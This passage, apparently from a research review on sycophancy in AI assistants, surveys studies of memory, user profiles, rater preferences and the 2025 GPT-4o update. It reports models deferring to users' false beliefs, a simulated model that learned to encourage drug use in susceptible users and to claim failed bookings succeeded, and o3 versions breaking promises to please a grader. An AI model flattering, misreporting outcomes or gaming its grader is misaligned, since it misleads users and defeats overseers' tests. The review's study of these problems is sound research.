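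But this result matches the theory less closely than it first appears, because every message in the test already contained the user's claim. The models had that information even without a profile, and in the roof example a stored note changes little when that is the case. The extra seven points must therefore come from something else in the profile, such as a sign of how much the belief matters to her, or a background that makes it sound more credible. If the profile lists the user as a nurse, for example, a model might be more likely to accept her mistaken medical claim, which would be closer to misplaced trust than to pandering.

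The control has a weakness too, because a stranger's profile may not fit the message. If a question about student housing follows a description of a retired farmer, a model could reasonably ignore the description. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of knowing the user from the effect of a profile that fits the question.

Long personal conversations also raised agreement by about two points, even when they came from a different invented person, so knowledge of the user can't explain the increase. Jain and colleagues saw something similar with synthetic conversations, although in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test, purely technical unrelated text had the opposite effect. Chatty, personal context seems to make models slightly more agreeable with anybody, and accurate information about the user raises agreement further, by a larger amount.

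When the technical text separated the profile from the question, the profile added 3.87 points (the gap between +2.42 and −1.45), a little over half of what it added when it came directly before the question. If an assistant inserts memory at the start of each conversation, the profile is closest to the user's question in the first message of a new chat. A user who starts a new chat to get an unbiased second opinion may therefore get the answer that her profile affects most, unless she also turns memory off.

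Without a profile, the AI models failed on 34% of messages from users who showed little openness to disagreement and 14% of messages from users who showed a lot. This fits the earlier economic models, in which human advisers have reason to agree with confident clients. But adding a profile had nearly the same effect on high-stakes claims (6.99 points) as on medium-stakes claims (6.94). An adviser who cared about the client's outcome would be more careful when the client had more to lose, and on average the AI models showed no sign of that.

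### The same user with the opposite opinion

Researchers can avoid the problem of ill-fitting profiles by reversing only the user's opinion and keeping everything else about her the same. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this as part of a study of 13 models, *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*. Their profiles listed ten attributes, including age, job, health, mood and preferences. When they reversed which of two options a user favored, 94.8% of the answers switched as well.

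Sincere error can't produce that result, but some of the switching may have been legitimate. Wang and colleagues kept only questions that a model could answer without knowing the user, and such questions can have more than one right answer. If two holiday destinations are equally good, an adviser should follow the client's taste. The test also covered only questions that had already drawn sycophantic answers, so the 94.8% figure doesn't show how common such answers are.

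In the same analysis, the researchers put 1,000 of those questions to models again with 20 different sets of user information. They classed 57.8% of the questions as showing a general tendency to sycophancy and only 5.5% as showing sycophancy tied to a specific profile. Together with the reversal test, this suggests that a user's stored preference determines which view an answer favors, but that models are about equally likely to pander to any user.

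The paper also reports an average "degradation" of 61.7% in sycophantic bias across the 13 models. This figure is the drop in points on a score when models were given both retrieved conversations and a user profile, not the share of answers that personalization made sycophantic. A judge model compared each answer with a general one and rated how far it had drifted toward the user's preferences. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale on which 100 means no drift. Averaged across the models, the score was about 87 with no user information, 67 with retrieved conversations, 31 with a profile and 25 with both.

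This score measures how much a profile shifts answers toward the user's preferences more than it measures dishonesty. Answers written without a profile are unlikely to reflect those preferences, and nine of the 13 models scored above 99 without one. An accurate answer would lose points for putting the user's favorite option first. The researchers accept that whether such shifts are harmful depends on the task.

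Retrieved conversations had much less effect than profiles here, as they did in most of Jain and colleagues' models, possibly because a profile states the user's preference outright, while the model has to infer it from a conversation. Memory systems that condense many chats into a summary may therefore carry more risk than those that look up old conversations when needed, though neither study tested the commercial versions. Jain and colleagues note that developers don't offer these memory features through the interfaces researchers use, so researchers have to build imitations.

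### When only the memory contains the opinion

Two benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, cover neutral questions from users, where the roof example suggests memory matters most.

Xiang and colleagues planted a user's mistaken belief in an earlier dialogue, then had the user ask a related factual question, such as whether the Great Wall is visible from space. They tested two models with seven memory systems. Without memory, the small model Qwen3-8B gave the answer that matched the user's mistake 27% of the time, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so 19% of the time. With a memory system, the rates rose to between 44% and 65% for Qwen and between 32% and 43% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's accuracy fell from 74% to between 56% and 63%.

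Models also made the user's mistake more often when they received the full earlier dialogue instead of extracted memories, in 45% and 33% of answers, so the memory software was not the only cause. Xiang and colleagues traced the errors of three memory systems on Qwen3-8B across all their tasks. In about 61% of cases, the system had retrieved the necessary information and the model still answered wrongly. Prompting DeepSeek with "Are you sure?", a question people often use to make an assistant think again, lowered its performance on average.

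Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models a list of about ten memories each, followed by a question worded so as not to reveal an opinion. When they replaced the user's memories with random ones from other users on a sample of 50 questions, failure rates fell from 59–100% to 6–42%. In a separate check, five models with no memories failed about 30% of the time on average. Some of the remaining failures may be grading errors, because the grading model was given the user's beliefs even when the answering model was not, and may have counted a coincidental resemblance as agreement.

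Both benchmarks show that the content of the memories changes the answers, but they don't establish that sycophancy is the cause. A stored line saying that a teacher once taught the user something is evidence, though poor, and a weak model may simply treat it as true. One way to check would be to store the same false claim as the opinion of a person the user has never met. If the model accepts whatever is in its memory, the source shouldn't matter. Jain and colleagues cite another group's study that comes close to this test, in which models agreed more with beliefs worded in the first person than in the third. So credulity is probably not the whole explanation, but it could account for a good part of these errors, particularly in a model as small as Qwen3-8B.

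### Why the failure rates differ so much

Pulipaka and colleagues found the highest failure rate, 98.61%, on financial questions, but they tested only four of them. Eighteen models answered each question, so the rate represents 71 failures in 72 answers. Failure rates for the other subjects, which had between 17 and 81 questions each, ranged from 89% to 96%.

Those rates are high largely because of how the researchers chose the questions. A search program generated sets of memories and questions, tried them on three models, and kept varying the ones that made the models fail. This produced 660 candidates. The researchers tried these on more models and removed near-duplicates, which left 441, and human reviewers cut those to 206. The benchmark also counts a model as failing if any one of three answers is bad. GPT-5.2 failed on 36% of questions when it answered once and on 59% when it answered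 three times. The rule raised the failure rate by 8 to 19 percentage points for ten of the other models, and by less for the remaining seven, which already failed on at least 93% of questions with a single answer.

A program selected the benchmark's sycophancy questions because models get them wrong, so the benchmark is better evidence that nearly every model has this weakness than of how often users would run into it. That makes it hard to accept Pulipaka and colleagues' claim that the questions approximate the risk in real use.

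| Test | What the model was given | What counted as failure | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, personal advice | Profile from a student's real chats | No hint that the user was wrong | 30–73% | From no clear change to +45 points |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Paragraph on an invented user, who then states a claim | A claim that needed correcting went uncorrected | 0.2–48% | +0.3 to +21 points |
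| Xiang and colleagues, factual questions | Mistaken belief from an earlier dialogue | Answer repeats the mistake | 19% and 27% | 32–65% |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Memories and questions selected to cause failure | Any of three answers defers to the memories | about 30% (five models) | 59–100% |

*OP-Bench* reports that memory lowered models' scores by 26% to 61%, but that total combines sycophancy with two other faults, mentioning irrelevant personal details and repeating the same ones. Fewer than a quarter of its 1,700 questions concern sycophancy, so the separate scores for those questions are more useful. When a question contained a factual mistake by the user, GPT-4o-mini scored 81 out of 100 for resistance without memory and between 38 and 44 with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 89 to between 56 and 62. When the user referred to a shared memory that didn't exist, Gemini scored only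 26 even without a memory system, so memory made an existing fault worse.

Among these estimates, Bhattacharjee and colleagues' seven points is probably the best guide to the average effect of a profile when the user is wrong about something. They didn't choose questions for making models fail, they tested many models, and they counted agreement as a failure only when the user needed correcting. But they wrote every message to invite agreement, so their estimate still describes difficult cases. None of these studies measures how often real users get worse answers because of the memories a commercial assistant has stored about them.

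### Profiles that made advice less agreeable

One large study partly contradicts the rest. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models short descriptions of invented users that covered age, education, work, intelligence and personality, but not opinions on the question. A judge model then compared each personalized answer with a generic one and chose which was more validating, which hedged more, and which more readily accepted the user's framing of the problem. If personalization had no effect, the judge would choose the personalized answer half the time.

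On 250 requests for personal advice, the personalized answers were more validating in 66% of comparisons and more hesitant in 70%, but they accepted the user's framing more readily in only 27%. The models thus challenged users more often when they had information about them, and Kelley and Riedl suggest they did so by using the user's traits to offer a different diagnosis of the problem. A good human adviser does something similar when he tells a cautious client that her real difficulty is putting off decisions.

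Kelley and Riedl also used the Reddit forum from Jain and colleagues' experiment, and there the descriptions made no difference to how models assigned blame. Jain and colleagues had found increases of up to 45 points on what looks like the same task. The two studies measured different things, but a difference in instructions could also explain much of the gap. Jain and colleagues told the models to personalize, while Kelley and Riedl didn't tell them how to use the description. If the instruction is responsible, developers could reduce the problem by rewriting a few lines of text. Nobody has yet tested this directly by giving models the same profile with and without the instruction.

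The descriptions were less benign in arguments. Kelley and Riedl had each model defend a position and then told it that the user strongly disagreed. In 73% of comparisons, the model was more open to the user's view when it had a description of that user. They also tested several kinds of added text on one model, Qwen 3 235B. A neutral passage had no effect, while a bare list of demographic facts made the model more open in 84% of comparisons. This looks like deference to a person, since a user's age and education have no bearing on, for example, whether biofuel is sustainable. However, being more open in one reply is much weaker than giving up the position.

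In ten-round debates, a description alone didn't make Qwen abandon its position more often. Qwen did so significantly more often when its opponent, a second copy of the model, argued from invented personal experience. Some of these changes may be reasonable, because a first-hand account can be evidence. These comparisons show only how often one answer beat another, not by how much, so the results can't be compared with the percentage points in the other studies.

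### Models that barely moved

GPT 5.1 didn't shift in Jain and colleagues' advice test, Claude 4.6 Opus hardly shifted in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment, and GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rate in Pulipaka and colleagues' benchmark. All three were recent models at the time, which might suggest that the problem is fading as models improve.

Wang and colleagues' results make this less certain. They tested GPT-5.4, a later model than either of the other two from OpenAI, and its score fell from 76 to 10 when it received a profile. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 49 to 1. These models may be good at correcting false statements and still slant their answers toward the user when no single statement is false. If so, a model could pass most sycophancy tests, because developers have tested for years whether models correct false statements, which is much easier to grade. The same model could still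 give the client with the employer's shares an accurate but comforting answer that mentions every risk but puts the emphasis in the wrong place. Both companies have since released newer models, and those models' results on one kind of test shouldn't be taken as evidence about the other.

Using a larger model or having it reason longer hasn't reliably helped either. In Pulipaka and colleagues' benchmark, larger versions of two models failed about as often as smaller ones, and versions that reasoned at length before answering failed about as often as those that didn't.

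### Needs and beliefs in the same test

The Indian insurance audit varied what a client needed independently of what she had heard. None of these experiments on language models does that. Wang and colleagues reversed a preference and left the rest of the profile unchanged, so their result shows that preferences matter but not whether they matter more than needs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues swapped whole profiles, which changed needs and beliefs together.

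Kelley and Riedl come closest to the right question, with 250 scenarios in which a user's long-term goal conflicts with what she wants now. Someone training for fitness, for example, may want extreme workouts when gradual progress would be less likely to injure her. Over ten rounds of pressure, Qwen increasingly sided with the immediate preference. A description of the user made no difference, but arguments from personal experience made Qwen do this significantly more often. However, each scenario contains only one goal and one conflicting preference, with no version in which the two agree or in which the goal changes and the preference stays the same.

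Pulipaka and colleagues also tested, in separate questions, whether models use memories that a good answer requires. Gemini 3 Pro fell short on only 4% of those questions, but it deferred to a stored belief at least once on every sycophancy question. GPT-5.2 deferred least often, on 59%, but failed to make full use of relevant memories on 23%. GPT-4o did badly on both tests, deferring on 88% and falling short on 53%. Across all 18 models, those that made better use of relevant memories were, if anything, slightly more likely to defer to beliefs, though the relationship was weak. An assistant that reliably remembers when a client retires may be no better at discounting her opinion of the shares. However, the benchmark put needs and beliefs in different questions, so it can't show which would affect the answer more if both were relevant to the same decision.

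## How training and human comparison reward agreement

The surveyor in the roof example agrees with the owner because he wants her to think well of him. A language model can agree without that motive, because training can make it repeat whatever people approved of in earlier answers.

What the owner later finds out about her roof affects the model only if the developer trains on it. The model's honesty therefore depends more on how often the people who judged the training answers knew which ones were right.

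### From a choice to a habit

Developers first train a model to predict text and then to imitate examples of good answers. Training from human comparisons usually comes next:

1. The model writes two answers to the same question. Asked about a roof, it might answer once that the roof needs replacing (R) and once that it can be left alone (L).
2. A person, called a rater, chooses the better answer.
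3. Developers train a second model, the reward model or preference model, on thousands of these choices. It learns to give each answer a score that predicts what raters would choose.
4. The first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely.

In the standard version, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

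Equal scores mean an even chance, and a gap of 0.24 means that raters choose A 56% of the time.

At the second step, a rater who can't check the answers picks the one that seems more likely to be right, which depends partly on what she already believed. The reward model is then trained on her choice, with no separate information about which answer is correct.

Suppose she gives R a probability of 0.7 and sees two answers without reasons. She will choose R whenever she can't check. If the model's evidence makes L 80% likely to be right and she checks a fraction q of the time, L wins 0.8q of the comparisons and R wins the rest, so L does better only if q is above 62.5%. A surveyor with the same evidence stayed honest with a 21% chance of being checked. Disagreeing lowered his reputation only a little, whereas here the answer that disagrees loses the whole comparison.

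Real answers include reasons, so raters don't simply choose the one that matches what they already thought. But if they choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 56% of the time, the reward model will score it slightly higher every time, and every update will push the assistant toward agreement. Enough training could turn this slight preference into near-constant agreement when the answers are otherwise equal. When the honest answer is also clearer or better supported, those qualities can outweigh the preference for agreement.

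How much training rewards agreement also depends on whether the rater is the user. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model usually knows nothing about the individual rater, so it can learn only what pleases raters on average. But if the rater wrote the question, any opinion in it is hers, and the model can please her by agreeing with it.

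### The early evidence on raters

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether raters favoured agreement in HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons that Anthropic had used in training. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether the answer matched the user's beliefs. They then estimated how well each feature predicted the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, though no feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal.

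The researchers next tested the preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a sycophantic answer above a plain correction 95% of the time. This figure exaggerates the problem because the correction gave no reasons, while the researchers had selected each sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts to make it convincing. Corrections that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

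Human raters who couldn't look anything up also mostly preferred the correction that came with an explanation, but they did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging somebody else's mistake, so the test measures whether people can recognise a persuasive falsehood more than whether they like hearing their own opinions repeated.

Optimizing answers against the preference model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Reinforcement learning, the fourth step above, increased some kinds of sycophancy in Claude 2. But using the same preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model reduced two of the three kinds measured. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, which suggests that human comparison was not the only cause.

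### An audit of three datasets

When Sharma and colleagues analyzed the comparisons, they didn't distinguish whether the users an answer agreed with were right or wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues made that distinction for three datasets, using the grading system they later applied to user profiles. In HH-RLHF, paid workers chose the more helpful answer from the user's point of view. In Chatbot Arena, visitors to a public website voted on pairs of answers to their own questions, usually from different models. In Community Alignment, people in five countries chose among four answers, which the researchers split into pairs.

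| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap, in points | Gap for inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +2.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +2.0 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +0.1 |

Raters often preferred agreement when the user was right. When the user made a valid factual claim, preferred answers were more likely to agree than rejected ones, by 14.5 points in HH-RLHF, 14.2 in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment. Raters also disliked answers that contradicted valid claims. In Chatbot Arena, preferred answers were 4.1 points less likely to do so than rejected ones, a difference twice as large as the voters' lean toward inappropriate agreement.

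When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points and HH-RLHF workers by 3.4, while Community Alignment raters favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3. Raters generally rewarded agreement more when the user seemed closed to disagreement, as the economic models of confident clients predict. When a mistaken user had invited criticism, Chatbot Arena voters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer.

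These results weaken the simple story that raters teach models to flatter, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude, but by less than the small gaps in the last column suggest. In 80 to 87% of pairs, either both answers agreed inappropriately or neither did, so a reward model could learn little about sycophancy from them. Where the two answers differed, raters chose the inappropriately agreeable one about 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. The first two figures are close to the one in the 56% example. These comparisons don't control for other qualities, though, so the winning answers may simply have been better written.

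Community Alignment's raters showed almost no preference for flattery, so it is hard to maintain that people who rate answers generally want it. But the other two datasets, both widely used, do show a slight preference for unwarranted agreement, which training could increase. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on any of the three, so they can't say whether that preference would grow or other qualities would outweigh it. Preferred answers were also more agreeable in all three datasets when two other models did the grading. But the three grading models agreed only moderately on which answers were inappropriate, and the share they flagged ranged from 31% to 42%, so a two-point gap is rather uncertain.

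Even if raters reward agreement only when the user is right, training could still produce sycophancy. If most users in the data are right, a reward model may learn to favour agreement in general. In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove that a learner that can't tell approval from accuracy can settle permanently into sycophancy or keep moving in and out of it.

### When a model does the rating

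Developers can replace human raters with a language model that scores answers against a written rubric. The scores then depend less on the rater's prior beliefs and more on the rubric's wording. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether rubrics for appealing values, such as empathy or supportiveness, would accidentally reward agreement.

The researchers started from about 3,600 values that earlier researchers had catalogued in real conversations with AI, and picked 20 because they seemed likely to favour sycophantic answers. Claude Opus then wrote a rubric for each value, from instructions that didn't mention sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that "validate" the user's views. The social harmony rubric told the judge to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, the researchers also used a rubric that prioritized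 its conceptual opposite.

They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, separately on each of the 40 rubrics for 1,000 steps. At each step the model wrote several answers to a prompt, and the judge scored them. The training method subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the spread of scores within the group. If one answer scores higher than the rest and the rest tie, training therefore reinforces it about as strongly whether its lead is small or large. Even a judge's slight preference for agreement can steadily influence the model.

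After training, the models agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time under the rubrics that emphasised a value and 36.93% under the opposite ones, a difference of 2.95 percentage points. The difference was positive for all 20 values and largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. The difference was 0.34 points after 10 steps, 1.07 after 250 and 1.66 after 500, so it was still growing when training stopped.

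A model trained with a neutral judge agreed inappropriately 37.89% of the time. Emphasising a value therefore raised the rate by about two percentage points, and the opposite rubrics lowered it by about one. When the researchers chose 20 values at random, the differences went in both directions. Kind values therefore don't necessarily produce sycophancy, but a rubric can unintentionally define kindness as agreement. The experiment shows that a model can learn this mistake in training, but one small model and 20 hand-picked values can't show how often developers make it.

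### A prize for being chosen

Comparing two answers might also make advisers more honest. Hörner and Onuchic study this possibility in a model where a judge uses her own rough knowledge to tell an expert from an ignorant speaker, or quack. Both speakers want only to be chosen. In the paper's main application, the judge is a human rater and the speakers are two chatbots, only one of which has access to the relevant information.

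Suppose the answer is a number between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. The expert knows the answer, and the quack has no information about it. The judge has a rough figure that may be wrong by up to 25 in either direction, so she can rule out any answer more than 25 away from it. The true answer always passes this check, so if the quack's answer fails, she knows who the expert is. If both answers pass, and the quack spreads his guesses evenly, each speaker is equally likely to be the expert.

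If she then tosses a coin, the quack only needs to pass the check as often as possible. An answer of 50 passes half the time, while 0 or 100 passes only a quarter of the time, so he will say 50, the answer she is most likely to find plausible. This is pandering, similar to that of the single adviser who wanted to look competent.

The judge can remove this temptation by favouring the less expected answer when both pass. In this example, she should choose a quack who passes with 50 42% of the time, and one who passes with 0 or 100 about 83% of the time. Every answer then gives him the same 21% chance of winning, so he gains nothing by answering near the middle. Favouring unusual answers doesn't make her less accurate, because she does it only when she has no reason to think either speaker is more likely to be the expert. The expert can't do better than tell the truth, which always passes. She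 picks the expert 79% of the time, and Hörner and Onuchic prove that no other rule or form of debate would improve on this.

A judge who has to choose between two equally credible advisers can reward them differently. That could not happen in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, where an adviser's reward was simply the client's opinion of him.

The quack still panders under some conditions. If true answers cluster around the middle, he may avoid the extremes. If the judge's rough figure could be off by any amount, he uses every answer but favours the middle ones. He also avoids extreme answers if the judge initially trusts him more than the other speaker. With a 60% initial chance of being the expert, he would guess only between about 17 and 83. A chatbot with a good reputation should therefore guess more cautiously than an unknown one when it doesn't know the answer. Researchers could test this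 by telling raters which system wrote each answer.

### Whether real raters resemble this judge

The audit suggests that raters don't behave like Hörner and Onuchic's judge, who would on average choose answers further from expectation than the ones rejected. In all three datasets, preferred answers were more agreeable than rejected ones. Contested factual claims, where the evidence doesn't settle who is right, are probably the closest match to the judge's ties. On these claims, the gap was 9.8 points in HH-RLHF, 7.8 in Chatbot Arena and 1.1 in Community Alignment. An adviser without expertise would therefore pander to raters in all three datasets, although those in Community Alignment were nearly indifferent.

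This comparison is loose because the audit measured agreement with the user's claim, not with what the rater expected. The user's claim and the rater's expectation are most likely to match in Chatbot Arena, where the voters had asked the questions themselves.

Other assumptions fit real training poorly. When a developer trains one model, both answers often come from that model, so there may be no better-informed speaker to identify. The raters in HH-RLHF were looking for the more helpful answer, which needn't come from the better-informed system. During training, a reward model also scores answers in place of the raters, and it could favour unexpected answers only if the raters had done so consistently.

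The theory still shows that comparison doesn't have to produce sycophancy. It suggests that developers could tell raters that if two answers seem equally credible, they should choose the one the user is less likely to expect. That would be risky with raters who know little about the subject, because they would often find a surprising answer credible when it was wrong.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI said the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April, changed the model's background instructions on Sunday night to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

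OpenAI first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Its fuller explanation of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change was an extra reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". It also believed that users' ratings had probably amplified the shift, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

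With the thumbs buttons, users rate responses to their own questions. A user may be asking because she doesn't know the answer, and she usually rates the response long before she could find out whether it was good advice. In terms of the roof example, her prior has its full effect on her rating, and the chance of checking is close to zero.

The decision to release the new model had the same weakness, because it relied on users' approval, which couldn't show whether the model was too eager to please. Before launch, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because of the users' response.

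OpenAI wrote that it had seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse but had no evidence that it "broadly increases it". The company had only just begun adding sycophancy tests to its release process, so it could have missed a broad effect. Later experiments with user profiles found increases in most of the models tested, though not for ChatGPT's own memory system. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment. It had made several changes at once and didn't publish a separate test of each, so it's unclear how much of the problem came from thumbs data.

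### Learning which users to flatter

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams and colleagues had simulated training on users' ratings. They used a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and had other language models play the users and rate its answers. In each round, they trained the small model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, then used the updated model in the next round.

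In one setting, users treated the model as a therapist, telling it about temptations such as taking drugs, and rated it highly if it encouraged them. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage them. In another, users asked it to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see what the tool had done, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

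Few real people would reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so the researchers reduced the share of such users to 2% and had the other 98% reward sensible advice. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and to advise the rest properly. It distinguished the two groups by background information in its input, which described some users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and others as independent. This follows from the incentives, since a model can get the highest total reward only by treating the two groups differently.

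Memory could therefore do harm during training as well as afterwards. A model that knows nothing about its users has to learn one way of responding that suits most of them, and here the 98% would have kept it honest. With a description of each user, it can learn to respond differently to the few who reward bad advice. Williams and colleagues mention ChatGPT's memory feature as a possible route to such behaviour.

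Ordinary tests would probably miss this behaviour. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original on the sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues, because those tests didn't include the cues that set off the bad advice. Mixing safety examples into the training data, up to three quarters of the total, barely reduced the harmful behaviour. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies about successful bookings in the booking setting, but the trained model began talking users out of their trips instead.

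The simulation's users were artificial, and the researchers designed the susceptible ones to reward bad advice, so the simulation can't show how often such training would go wrong in practice. The GPT-4o episode later confirmed part of the worry, because the model became more sycophantic after OpenAI began rewarding thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI didn't report whether the updated model treated some users differently from others. An average over all users could hide such a difference, as it did in the simulation.

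### Learning what the grader wants

All these accounts treat sycophancy as a habit that training instils. A model might also learn, more generally, to work out what its grader rewards and supply that. A grader here means any automated process that scores the model's answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training.

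A model that acts to get its grader's approval behaves the same as one that acts on its developers' intentions, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell them apart, the researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers used documents because a model given the same claims in a prompt might treat them as a test.

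Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the grader's supposed preference grew from 16 points to 78. The researchers found a similar but less uniform trend with harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader when it disagreed with users or OpenAI's leadership. The results changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between users and the leadership and left the grader out.

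A late version of o3 is therefore closer than most AI systems to the adviser in the economic models, whose advice depends on what he gains from it. It panders to the grader, which means flattering users if the grader is a user's thumbs-up, but not necessarily otherwise. If the developer adds a grader that penalises sycophancy, such a system should become more candid wherever it expects to be graded, but perhaps not elsewhere. A good score on a sycophancy test would then be weak evidence of how it advises people in private.

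Højmark and colleagues tested unfinished versions of o3 and limit their conclusions to coding and related tasks. They suggest that a model may take its graders into account when coding, where tests usually decide the score, but please the user out of habit in ordinary conversation. Researchers could study advice with the same method, by giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs about whether its grader rewards agreement and then asking both about the client's shares.

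## What agreeable advice does to users, and whether they want more of it

In the roof example, pandering did much less harm to owners who expected it than to owners who trusted every surveyor. An agreeable AI assistant should likewise do less harm if its users give its agreement less weight because they know it agrees easily.

### How a careful user can still be misled

The economic models usually assume that clients know how their advisers behave. A user of an AI assistant has to work this out from the same conversations she relies on for information. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated how well an ideal Bayesian would manage this. Such a reasoner changes her beliefs by exactly as much as the evidence warrants, given what she assumes about its source. The researchers wanted to explain cases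 in which long chatbot conversations left people certain of outlandish beliefs.

In their example, a user wonders whether vaccines are dangerous. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion. The more she believes that vaccines are dangerous, the more likely she is to say so.
2. The chatbot finds two relevant news reports, each either alarming or reassuring.
3. It passes on one claim. An impartial chatbot picks a report at random. A sycophantic one picks whatever best supports what she just said, and may invent it.
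4. She revises her belief, which affects what she says in the next round.

Suppose vaccines are safe, and each time a user asks about them, a chatbot has two reports to choose from. Each report has a 60% chance of being reassuring; if vaccines were dangerous, the chance would be 40%. When the user voices a fear, an impartial chatbot picks a report at random and gives her an alarming one 40% of the time. A sycophantic chatbot that never invents anything gives her an alarming one whenever at least one of the two is alarming, which is 64% of the time. If she thinks it picks at random, each alarming report multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 1.5. She then voices fear more often and hears more alarming reports. If she starts from even odds, she becomes 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous once she has heard twelve more alarming reports than reassuring ones, even though every report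 was true.

A user who knows that the chatbot always supports her when it can should react differently. After she voices a fear, an alarming report should multiply her odds of danger by only about 1.3, because she would probably have heard one anyway. A reassuring report should divide those odds by 2.25, because it means both reports were reassuring. Discounting therefore means giving less weight to agreement and more to disagreement, which moves her toward the truth on average.

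In the simulation, though, even the informed user had to estimate as she went along how often the chatbot pandered. She did much better than the naive user, who ended up certain of the falsehood half the time if the chatbot always pandered and could invent support. But a chatbot that pandered in 10 to 50% of its replies still misled her more often than an impartial one did. Above 50%, the risk fell because she noticed the pandering. She found pandering harder to detect when the chatbot selected true statements than when it invented support, so a chatbot limited to the truth misled her more often than one that could lie.

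The risk to each informed user is small. Averaged over all the rates of pandering she considers possible, she can become 99% sure of a falsehood at most about 1% of the time. Chandra and colleagues respond that a small rate can still affect many people when a product has hundreds of millions of users. Their user also has no source except the chatbot and never learns the truth, which is rarely the case for real people, but real people reason less well than she does.

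### Whether real users discount

Users seem to discount sycophancy when they can see it. In an experiment with 224 people, *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025) varied whether a model complimented users and whether it changed its position to match theirs. Changing position lowered trust in the model that gave compliments but raised trust in the one with a neutral tone. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), a study of 100 people, participants trusted a model less after using a version that agreed with their factual errors. Open flattery and checkable errors thus make users wary, but quiet agreement on matters they can't check may not.

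*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) gave novices a technical task and two chatbots, one much more sycophantic than the other. The participants mostly didn't notice how sycophancy affected the answers. One remarked that the less sycophantic chatbot warned of more mistakes while the other "just validated my ideas", but thought the wording of the prompts might explain the difference. Another participant kept believing a mistaken theory after the less sycophantic chatbot disputed it, and rated that chatbot as unreliable.

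In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied Reddit discussions and found that some users check for sycophancy by comparing answers across assistants and testing whether one assistant's answers are consistent. But people dealing with trauma or isolation often wanted the affirmation, so noticing sycophancy doesn't always lead users to discount it.

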